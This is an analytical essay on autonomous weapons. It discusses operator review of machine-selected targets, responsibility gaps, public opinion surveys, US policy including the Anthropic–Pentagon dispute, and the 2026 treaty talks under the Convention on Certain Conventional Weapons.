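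Jenkins and Purves think using the machine in a case like this would be consistent with respect, provided that sending soldiers would be permissible and the machine would cause fewer civilian casualties. Their argument has a small gap, because sparing a civilian doesn't make up for an insult to a fighter. But civilians' claim to live seems stronger than the gunmen's claim to a human decision, at least when the army can be fairly confident about the casualty numbers. Someone might still keep the veto if they give a lot of weight to the fact that the gunmen, not the army, would kill those civilians.

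### A reviewer who only confirms

These arguments support keeping the operator only if she actually makes a decision. According to The Strategy Bridge, people maintain respect for those they attack as long as they still decide to kill or act on a decision-support system's output. This view is too generous if acting on the output means only pressing a button. The reviewer in the earlier example approves nine in ten of the machine's targets without judging them. The weapon attacks about 110 people, and she has considered only about eight of them. She pressed the button for the other 102 or so without anyone considering whether they should die. Experiments suggest that deference is common, although how common depends heavily on the task.

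An operator's refusal rate alone doesn't show whether she is deciding. If she looks at each man, checks for a rifle and for any sign of surrender, and then approves, she has made a decision, even if she agrees with the machine every time for a month. A more useful test is whether she would have refused if one of the men had raised his hands. If she would have approved the shot anyway, she gave him neither respect nor a chance of mercy.

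A reviewer who trusts the machine without looking might still act for the right reasons. A doctor can treat a patient because a laboratory test came back positive, without repeating the test, and a reviewer can approve a shot because software with an excellent record has identified a fighter. But the commander could have had the same reason when he activated the weapon. In that case, the reviewer's approval adds another person who trusts the machine, but no new information about the man in the yard.

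Even a careful reviewer sees the case as the software presents it. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (*International Affairs*, 2026) argues that decision-support systems are active participants in decisions rather than passive tools. The software does influence the decision, though "participant" may be a misleading word for something that can't be held responsible. Before the reviewer makes her judgment, the software has selected one person out of a thousand to show her, drawn a red box around him, and perhaps labeled him "hostile".

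A more accurate machine makes this problem worse, because the operator has more reason to defer to it. If she knows that it identifies fighters more accurately than she does, she has good reason to let it decide who is a fighter. But its accuracy gives her no reason to let it decide whether to spare a man who is one. An army that wanted more from her than a signature could tell her to assume that the identification is right and ask whether there is still a reason not to kill him. She would need a clear enough picture and enough time to answer, and she would need to know that her commander wouldn't punish her for deciding to spare him.

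## Who is responsible when no person approved the strike?

Suppose the army removes the operator, and the village drone kills a farmer it has mistaken for a fighter. His family will want to know who is responsible. Matthias (2004) describes the general problem in *The responsibility gap*. He says it is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. With ordinary machines, it is rarely difficult to decide who is responsible. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

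Machines that learn while in use don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias argues that an expert can't always check such a machine's decisions, because people build some of these machines for places where no expert is available. That applies to a drone that has to work while the enemy jams its radio link, but not to the village, where the army has an operator and is considering whether to remove her. An army can also turn off learning in a drone's software before testing the drone, so that the results apply to the machine it launches.

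### Sparrow's case against the weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the problem into an argument against using autonomous weapons at all. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine knows they have surrendered and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues:

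1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers aren't responsible, unless they were negligent.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because he didn't control the machine's choice.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So the army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the first step partly as a matter of respect for the people killed, and says their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds the practical reason that courts can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify a culprit. He accepts that accidents sometimes happen without anyone being responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result.

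The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. If the machine learns from experience, it may also do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks punishing the machine would have to make it suffer, in a way that would move people to sympathy. A machine that could suffer like that would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

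The step about the commander is the most doubtful. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and he is responsible if it does. Sparrow agrees that the same reasoning covers existing autonomous weapons. He thinks holding the officer responsible stops being fair once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but who aren't responsible for what they do. Holding nobody responsible would still be unfair to the people killed.

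By this standard, the village drone is closer to artillery than to a child soldier. It has no aims of its own, and it misidentifies civilians at a rate the army has measured. Sparrow's argument applies better to the systems that *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* describes, which use large language models to turn a commander's instruction into smaller goals. If an officer told such a system to maintain air superiority over a sector, it could choose what to watch and what to intercept, and change its priorities without human approval, but the officer would still have decided to give it the instruction.

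### Who can answer for the farmer's death?

Under military law's doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that the doctrine can't cover a robot, because a robot has no mental state and so can't commit the underlying crime. Prosecutors could still charge the commander with a crime of his own, but Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that they would have to show intent, knowledge or recklessness. A commander who sent the drone into a jungle after it had failed its jungle tests might well be reckless, but one who relied on good tests in similar villages would not be. In that case, the farmer's family would have nobody to blame under criminal law.

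Armies already divide responsibility between ranks, since superiors limit what soldiers may do. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks an autonomous weapon's creators and their civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for it in the same way. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, takes a similar view and treats the weapon as a sophisticated tool. This answer works well when someone in the chain did their job badly. If an engineer hid poor results or a general set the confidence threshold too low, that person is to blame even though someone else launched the drone. But if everyone acted reasonably, no one is to blame.

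Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers the most careful defence of the view that the commander is responsible. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if

- it would occur in all relevantly similar situations in which he gave a certain order, and
- it would not occur in any of them if he didn't give the order.

A commander who sends a drone to patrol a large area doesn't control whether it bombs a particular truck, because in a similar situation the drone might have bombed another truck or none. But he controls whether the army risks a wrongful bombing at all. Himmelreich compares him to a killer who switches on a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer just because he can't choose which captive dies.

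But the killer meant to kill someone innocent, and the commander didn't. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The leader has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise, but she isn't blameworthy unless she decided negligently or recklessly. Similarly, the officer who launched the drone has to answer to the farmer's family, even if he did nothing wrong.

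The control in this argument amounts to little more than control over whether to launch the drone. Himmelreich adds that anyone can foresee mistakes, but an officer can know that a weapon may fail without knowing how often it will. He needs reliable test results to explain what risk he accepted and why, and launching without them may be reckless. So testing a weapon properly makes it easier to hold someone responsible for using it, even if the software remains unpredictable in each case. Wood (2024) makes the simpler point that someone almost always decided to deploy the weapon.

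### Paying without blaming

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) accepts that sometimes no individual will be guilty, and wants states to pay instead. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. Crootof proposes strict liability for autonomous weapons, so the state would pay for the harm however careful it had been. Under a negligence rule, the farmer's family would have to prove that someone was careless, which she thinks would be nearly impossible with such complicated machines. Having to pay for every wrongful killing would also give a state a reason to use the weapon less often, which would help with the worry that safer attacks lead to more attacks.

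Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that military AI makes it harder to hold individuals responsible but finds no special difficulty in holding states responsible. Making states pay is harder. Crootof notes that only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and that the United States, China, Russia and France had not. She suggests a special tribunal, with independent lawyers who could bring cases for victims.

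States may be more willing to pay compensation than to admit fault. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States soon offered compensation, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and according to Crootof, nobody on the ship or in the Navy was publicly punished. Payments also have to be large to change how states behave. Crootof cites a figure of about $32 million for US payments to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007, a tiny sum in wars that cost hundreds of billions.

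Compensation would help the farmer's family live without his income, but it wouldn't meet Sparrow's demand that a person answer for his death. In Himmelreich's account, the commander can answer for it, though he may not deserve blame. Only the approaches based on recklessness or negligence give grounds for blaming someone, and they give none when everyone was careful.

### Blaming the nearest person

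Keeping an operator to approve the strike may not close the responsibility gap, for a reason the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest person often absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practiced because the automation usually did it. Much of the public blame fell on them.

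In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its software had detected her several seconds before the crash but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. They said the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If she wasn't watching the road, she deserved some blame, but Uber had also chosen to rely on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

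Sparrow anticipated a similar problem for weapons with the example of a fighter pilot whose computer combines radar and other data into icons that mark each aircraft as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, it isn't clear that the pilot is to blame. An operator overseeing a strike in a village might never learn that the software had discarded a report about police in the area, so it would be unfair to blame her for not considering it.

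It would also be unfair to judge the reviewer only by the outcome of each decision. The less accurate reviewer in the earlier example, whose errors are independent of the machine's, refuses attacks on 31 of the 113 people the machine flags, and 14 of those 31 are combatants. If her commander reprimands her every time a combatant gets away, she will learn to approve everything, and the weapon will attack 18 civilians instead of one or two. The army knew when it gave her a veto that some of her refusals would be wrong. She deserves blame for a refusal only if she was careless or acted in bad faith, for instance by sparing a combatant because he was her cousin.

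Suppose software that is more accurate than the human reviewer marks a man as a civilian. If the reviewer overrules it and shoots him, without any information the software lacked, and he turns out to be a farmer, it is fair to blame the reviewer.

When a reviewer approves a strike that the machine got wrong, her responsibility depends largely on whether she looked at the video. Suppose the machine mistook a farmer's hoe for a weapon, and the army shows the same video to ten other trained reviewers, with the same time limit and without telling them how the strike ended. If nine of them also approve the strike, the fault probably lies with the video, the training or the time limit. If nine notice the hoe, she was probably careless. Even then, her commander shares the blame if he gave her 50 targets an hour.

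People may judge reviewers differently depending on whether they agreed with the machine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients had come to harm. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants were more lenient towards doctors who followed the advice than towards those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice received no similar leniency. If military investigators react the same way, agreeing with the machine will often be safer for a reviewer's career.

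### What happened after Kabul

Armies often blame nobody for a strike that kills civilians, not even the person most directly involved. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one for the Kabul drone strike that killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians. Two senior commanders had recommended better procedures but no discipline, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin agreed. The Pentagon had already offered the family condolence payments.

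The outcome seems to be typical. That same month, The New York Times published military assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from the American air war in the Middle East. None of the records it received contained a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, though some of the reports were probably mistaken, and the military may have recorded some punishments elsewhere. One exception followed the 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members, including a general, but brought no criminal charges.

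This record doesn't refute Sparrow, who requires only that it be *possible* to hold someone responsible. The Pentagon could have punished people for the Kabul strike if it had found them negligent. But such punishment is rare, which matters to anyone who wants to keep the operator so that someone will face consequences.

### Fewer deaths with nobody to blame

Suppose the army has to choose between an operator with the final say, who would attack 45 civilians in the village, and the machine alone, which would attack 18. Assume that everyone attacked dies and that nobody is to blame for the 18 deaths, as Sparrow might say of a more autonomous machine. The operator wouldn't be to blame for all 45 deaths, because some of her mistakes would be honest ones. If one in five of her mistakes were careless, she would be to blame for nine deaths and nobody would be to blame for the other 36, twice as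 many as with the machine. The operator would leave fewer deaths with nobody to blame than the machine only if more than 60% of her mistakes were careless, and an army with an operator like that should replace her.

Sparrow could reply that families need an explanation as well as someone to blame. The operator can tell them what she saw and why she fired. A commander can explain why he launched the drone and how it had performed in tests, but perhaps not why it targeted this man. That would be a real loss to the farmer's family. But few families seem likely to accept two and a half times the risk of losing a son in return for a better explanation if he died.

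A more persuasive reason to care about responsibility is that it can save lives. Officers who expect to answer for wrongful deaths may test their weapons more carefully and avoid using them where they work badly. If removing the operator made commanders so careless that the machine's false-positive rate rose from 2% to 5%, the extra deaths would offset all 27 lives saved.

An army could guard against this without giving the operator the final say. Before each launch, it could name an officer to answer for the decision and require that officer to sign off on the test results and the limits on area, time and targets. It could also pay victims' families whether or not anyone was at fault. These measures may not win over the public. In the survey experiment *Algorithmic Aversion?*, telling Americans that officers would be accountable did not reduce their opposition. The measures would work equally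 well if the operator had a veto. She would then be responsible for examining each target carefully, and the officer who chose the machine for relying on it.

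## Do people still want a human decision when the machine errs less?

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons when pollsters describe them in general terms. In December 2018 Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about using them in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* puts support at 22%. Supporters outnumbered opponents 50% to 37% in India, and Israelis split evenly. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, and its coordinator, Mary Wareham, cited the results when she called for a ban in Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to "Killer Robots"* (2019).

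Ipsos didn't say how often the weapons would misidentify anyone, or ask people to choose between a weapon and a human operator. Someone who opposed the weapons might dislike all air strikes, expect machines to kill more civilians, or think machines shouldn't kill people however accurate they are. Only the last view is a reason to keep the village operator if the drone makes fewer mistakes than she does.

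In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. When a later Ipsos survey, cited in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked opponents for their reasons, 66% agreed that letting machines kill would "cross a moral line" and 42% worried about technical failures. Better software might answer the worry about failures, but not the moral objection. Some opponents must have held both views, and the percentages don't show which mattered more to them.

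### The dictates of public conscience

Polls have some legal relevance because of the Martens clause. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, when delegates couldn't agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Under the modern version in Additional Protocol I, custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers.

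Human Rights Watch cited the clause in its 2012 report against autonomous weapons. Carpenter wanted to know whether the public felt the revulsion that the report claimed. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, she reports that most Americans opposed the weapons, as did most of the military personnel in her survey. In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Millar and Moon (2015) also think the clause gives the public a say about new weapons, but warn that the design of many polls biases the answers.

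Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the clause has by itself. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called it an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, yet the court did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would always be unlawful. A lawyer who thinks the Protocol's rules on attacks already cover autonomous weapons can also argue that the clause adds little.

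A poll may not measure conscience, either. People can answer in a few seconds about a weapon they have never thought about, then change their minds when they learn more. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this and found that opposition fell when he told some Americans that autonomous weapons would be more effective than the alternatives or would protect US troops. He tried only descriptions that favoured the weapons. He defends this choice in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), saying that Carpenter had already found opposition and he wanted to see whether anything would reduce it. He strongly suspects that describing the weapons as worse would increase it.

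### Choosing between two drones

The experiment that Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report in *Algorithmic Aversion?* is much closer to the village case. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force suspects a training camp in a village, and its commander can send one of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for one, and a computer program chooses it for the other. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants had to pick a drone even if they wanted neither.

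The researchers told one group nothing more and gave other groups figures, supposedly from earlier operations, for each drone's risk of misidentifying civilians. They kept these risks fairly low so that the strike would seem plausible, and based them partly on data suggesting that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian.

With no stated risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The other results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing it (7 to 93 in the first group) between groups. Equal risks doubled the odds. A modestly lower risk for the autonomous drone multiplied them by about ten compared with equal risks, and a much lower risk multiplied them by only another 1.24, a difference that could easily be chance. Starting from 7%, these ratios imply roughly the following shares:

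| Stated risk of misidentifying civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None stated | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 13% |
| Modestly lower for the autonomous drone | 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 66% |

The doubling is less certain than the big jump. It loses statistical significance if the analysis excludes people who misremembered the stated risk, or if it weights the sample to match the US population.

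About 87% of participants chose the human pilot when the pilot and the machine posed equal risk to civilians. When the pilot was modestly less accurate, about 39% still did. So roughly half the public represented here seems to want a human decision only if it doesn't increase the danger to civilians. About a third still wants one when it increases the danger considerably.

That third is surprisingly large. A civilian in the village would prefer the less accurate operator only if he thought the indignity of being killed by a machine was at least one and a half times as bad as death itself. But the participants were Americans judging a strike in Nigeria, so their choice put other people at risk.

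Respondents also had fewer options than an army has. They could send a human pilot or a machine that acted alone, but not a machine that needed a person's approval to fire. That option might have appealed both to people who wanted fewer mistakes and to people who wanted a human decision. The 61% who chose the autonomous drone therefore weren't rejecting human review.

Limited evidence suggests that many people would like the machine to advise and a human to decide. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies of driving, law, medicine and the military. They tested several ways to make the machine more acceptable, including limiting it to an advisory role. Some showed promise, but none easily removed the aversion.

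### Accountable officers and dignity

Another group in the drone experiment read that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This made no significant difference, either then or when the researchers repeated the comparison in a larger survey. Of the 1,037 respondents in that survey, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. But people with these concerns were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. When participants explained their choices in their own words, only 8 of the 216 in the group with no stated risks mentioned responsibility.

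To study dignity, the researchers contacted the original participants again a month later, and 836 replied. They rated how much they agreed that even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and that a machine that carried out executions by itself would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who agreed more strongly were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The link was no longer significant among people who had read that the autonomous drone was safer, and it weakened when the researchers weighted the sample.

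In the larger survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the human-piloted drone and by the computer-controlled one, although philosophers have built much of the case against these weapons on dignity. Fewer, 41%, thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. These people were more likely to choose the human pilot, but those who thought it less dignified were not. Many people may share the philosophers' discomfort but describe it differently. Nobody who explained their choice used the word "dignity", but some wrote that killing should be done by human hands or that humans have compassion.

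### Moral objection or disbelief?

The people who still chose the pilot when told that the machine was safer may have had a moral objection, or they may not have believed the figures. Americans start out expecting the machine to make more mistakes than a pilot. In a separate survey, 300 people who read the scenario without any stated risks put the risk of misidentification, on average, at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Both estimates are so high that many people may have been guessing, but the gap explains part of the preference for a pilot.

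Perceived risk doesn't fully explain the preference for a pilot, since people who estimated roughly equal risks still tended to prefer one. Some may have had other practical worries, such as the drone doing something unexpected, which are easy to confuse with a moral objection. Bigman and Gray provide better evidence of a moral objection. They found that people disliked machines making moral decisions even when the decisions turned out well, partly because people think machines can't fully think or feel.

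Claiming a much bigger safety advantage apparently persuaded few more participants than claiming a modest one. If sceptical participants had believed half of whatever advantage the researchers claimed, the bigger claim should have persuaded many more of them. This also suggests that those who remained sceptical either dismissed the figures completely or didn't think accuracy settled the matter. But with about 200 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase of ten percentage points.

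But among people told that the machine was safer, dignity scores didn't reliably help predict who still wanted a human to decide, as they should have if most of those people were objecting on principle. The scale is crude, though, because it mixes views about machines with views about how to treat terrorists and prisoners. Someone who simply thinks that a person should decide might get a middling score.

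The researchers asked participants what risk they had read about, but participants could remember the number without believing it. It would be better to ask them, just after they read the figures, how many civilians they expected each drone to misidentify. Anyone who expected fewer mistakes from the machine and still chose the pilot would have some objection other than the machine's error rate.

In a law review article, Woods (2022) attributes much of this behaviour to bias. He says people routinely prefer humans to better-performing robots on the roads and in courts, hospitals and the military, and that this harms them. He is right about someone who has good evidence that the machine is safer and refuses to believe it. But doubting a figure from "previous operations" can be sensible. Targeting software that worked in Afghanistan did much worse in the Philippines, so it was reasonable for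 a participant to suspect that the Nigerian village might differ from the test sites. Someone who believes the figures and still wants a person to decide isn't misjudging the machine's performance, but they owe the villagers a reason for the extra danger.

### Beyond the United States

The same pattern seems to hold in other countries. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the information about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the risk information, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. The second finding eases the concern that the Boko Haram scenario raised approval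 because many people will accept almost any weapon against terrorists. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system got the lowest rating in every country. Removing human intervention lowered ratings more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones.

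Even so, the average rating for the autonomous defence system was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper puts the middle at 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) This looks much more favourable than the 61% opposition Ipsos found in 2018, but we can't conclude that attitudes have softened, because Ipsos asked about lethal weapons in war generally, while this question described a defensive system attacking enemy units and didn't mention civilians.

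Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people thought it wrong in principle for machines to make life-and-death decisions. Those who did gave the autonomous defence system lower ratings, but this objection hardly predicted views on military AI as a whole. Belief in AI's general benefits predicted ratings of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as the moral objection did. People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive. The researchers suggest that some of them may fear falling behind an enemy that has it. The survey didn't give an error rate, so these results don't show how people would respond to one.

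### Can changeable attitudes support a ban?

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka doubt that the public would support a ban for long if machines became better than people at identifying targets. They advise campaigners to combine warnings about accidents with the argument that automated killing is wrong in itself, since the warnings could become less persuasive as technology improves. This is sound advice about persuasion, but the argument that automated killing is wrong in itself also has to be true. Their results suggest that most people give it less weight than civilian lives.

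Attitudes that depend on error rates can still support a ban for now. Most participants accepted the autonomous drone only after reading that it was safer, and no public test shows that machines are better than people at identifying lawful targets among civilians. A government could reasonably tell voters that it will prohibit these weapons until independent tests show that they are. But it couldn't cite the same voters' opposition as grounds for a permanent ban, because many of them would change their minds after such a result.

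People who change their minds for that reason can still be acting on conscience. Someone who opposes a drug because it kills patients, and supports it once chemists have made it safe, has the same moral concern throughout. If public conscience includes a concern for civilians, the Martens clause is an awkward basis for a rule that would cause more civilian deaths. The clause could more easily support a veto, or a ban on weapons that nobody has shown to be safe.

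Participants in the experiments also judged a single strike, not a treaty. Someone might tell the commander in Nigeria to send the more accurate drone and still want every state to give up such weapons, because they expect other armies to use worse ones or to start more wars. To find out whether people hold both views, researchers would have to ask the same people about the strike and a treaty, giving them the same error rates for both.

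They would also need to ask people who live where the weapons might be used. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey anyone in an active war zone, such as Ukraine, and no one has asked villagers in northern Nigeria to choose between the two drones.

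## What forms of human control do states require or propose?

The United States doesn't require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Its main policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment need not include approving each attack, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further input from an operator and explains how to get permission to build one.

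A commander might exercise enough judgment by choosing where and when to launch the weapon. The phrase has lacked a clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Michael Horowitz, who was a Pentagon official when the directive came out and later co-wrote the West Point study, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

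Even so, an army couldn't simply set the village drone to fire by itself. Panels of three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that fire only at targets an operator has selected are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against threats such as incoming missiles. A drone that chooses which men in a village to kill would need the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waived it for urgent military need.

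The officials have to check that the weapon has done well in realistic tests and that its design accounts for the risk to people who aren't targets. But the directive sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require them to compare the weapon's mistakes with and without an operator. It requires only that unintended attacks fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon can still do its job. Officials could therefore allow a machine that outperformed its reviewer to fire alone, but the directive wouldn't require anyone to remove the reviewer.

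This text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how he would address the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' use of their own judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

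Other documents suggest that the Pentagon is moving toward less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers an April 2026 targeting doctrine that describes an expected move from people starting actions to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. These statements are compatible, since the doctrine is about the future and the response describes current practice, which the Pentagon could change without breaking any rule. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon is also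 setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to have working by October 2027.

Congress may write some of these requirements into law. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would keep the phrase about appropriate judgment and require that people be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. Liang adds that it would require records of how the weapon selected its targets and a register of failures and near misses. The bill would put people on the loop but wouldn't require them to approve each attack. The House version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. Congress had passed neither by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

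### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from military contractors (Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

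Anthropic's objection to the weapons was mainly about reliability. The day before the ban, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best current AI models weren't reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to help improve their reliability, and that the weapons also needed oversight and safeguards that didn't exist yet. Hiebert likewise describes the refusal as lasting until the models could be trusted not to hit civilians or friendly soldiers. Better test results and safeguards could answer Amodei's objection, because he did not claim that only a person may decide to kill. Anthropic also had no general objection to helping people choose targets. US forces reportedly used Claude to plan strikes on Iran within hours of the ban.

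Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. In public, neither side wanted Claude to pick and kill people by itself in 2026, but they disagreed about who should decide when that might change. The government answered in the June memorandum that no company may be able to block or disable an AI system that US forces depend on.

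OpenAI signed a replacement deal on the day of the ban. Its national security chief argued that the deal was sound because OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, so nobody could build them into a weapon. But a drone with a data link could attack a target that a distant model had chosen, so restricting models to the cloud doesn't by itself keep a person involved in the decision to attack.

A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a rule. It applies to only one company, which can reverse it, and it does not cover the specialised image-recognition software that drones already carry.

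### Two more years of treaty talks

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Their review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. A group of government experts will do the work and recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to A News. The conference chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

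Most states wanted more than this. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to an Associated Press report published by the broadcaster WFTV. The month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations, according to the ICRC. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' existing draft.

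The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. In 2023, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". China has at times supported some kind of ban, but Hiebert describes its position as deliberately ambiguous, and its army is developing AI that can find and strike targets. A treaty without these countries could still bind others, but it would not cover some of the armies most likely to field the weapons.

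The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". ThePrint says this is meant to ensure that weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention still comply with the law of armed conflict. Because the definition covers weapons that act without human intervention, the phrase cannot mean that a person must approve each attack, and the same is true of the American directive. The control appropriate for a ship's defences against missiles could be quite different from that appropriate for the village.

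A more accurate machine may need less human control if control matters only as a means of obeying the law, but accuracy doesn't reduce the duty if states owe control separately. Early in 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part with obligations specific to these weapons. This is a small hint that the duty is separate, but not every state accepts that it is. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker who appears to be Turkey's delegate says the references to judgment and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

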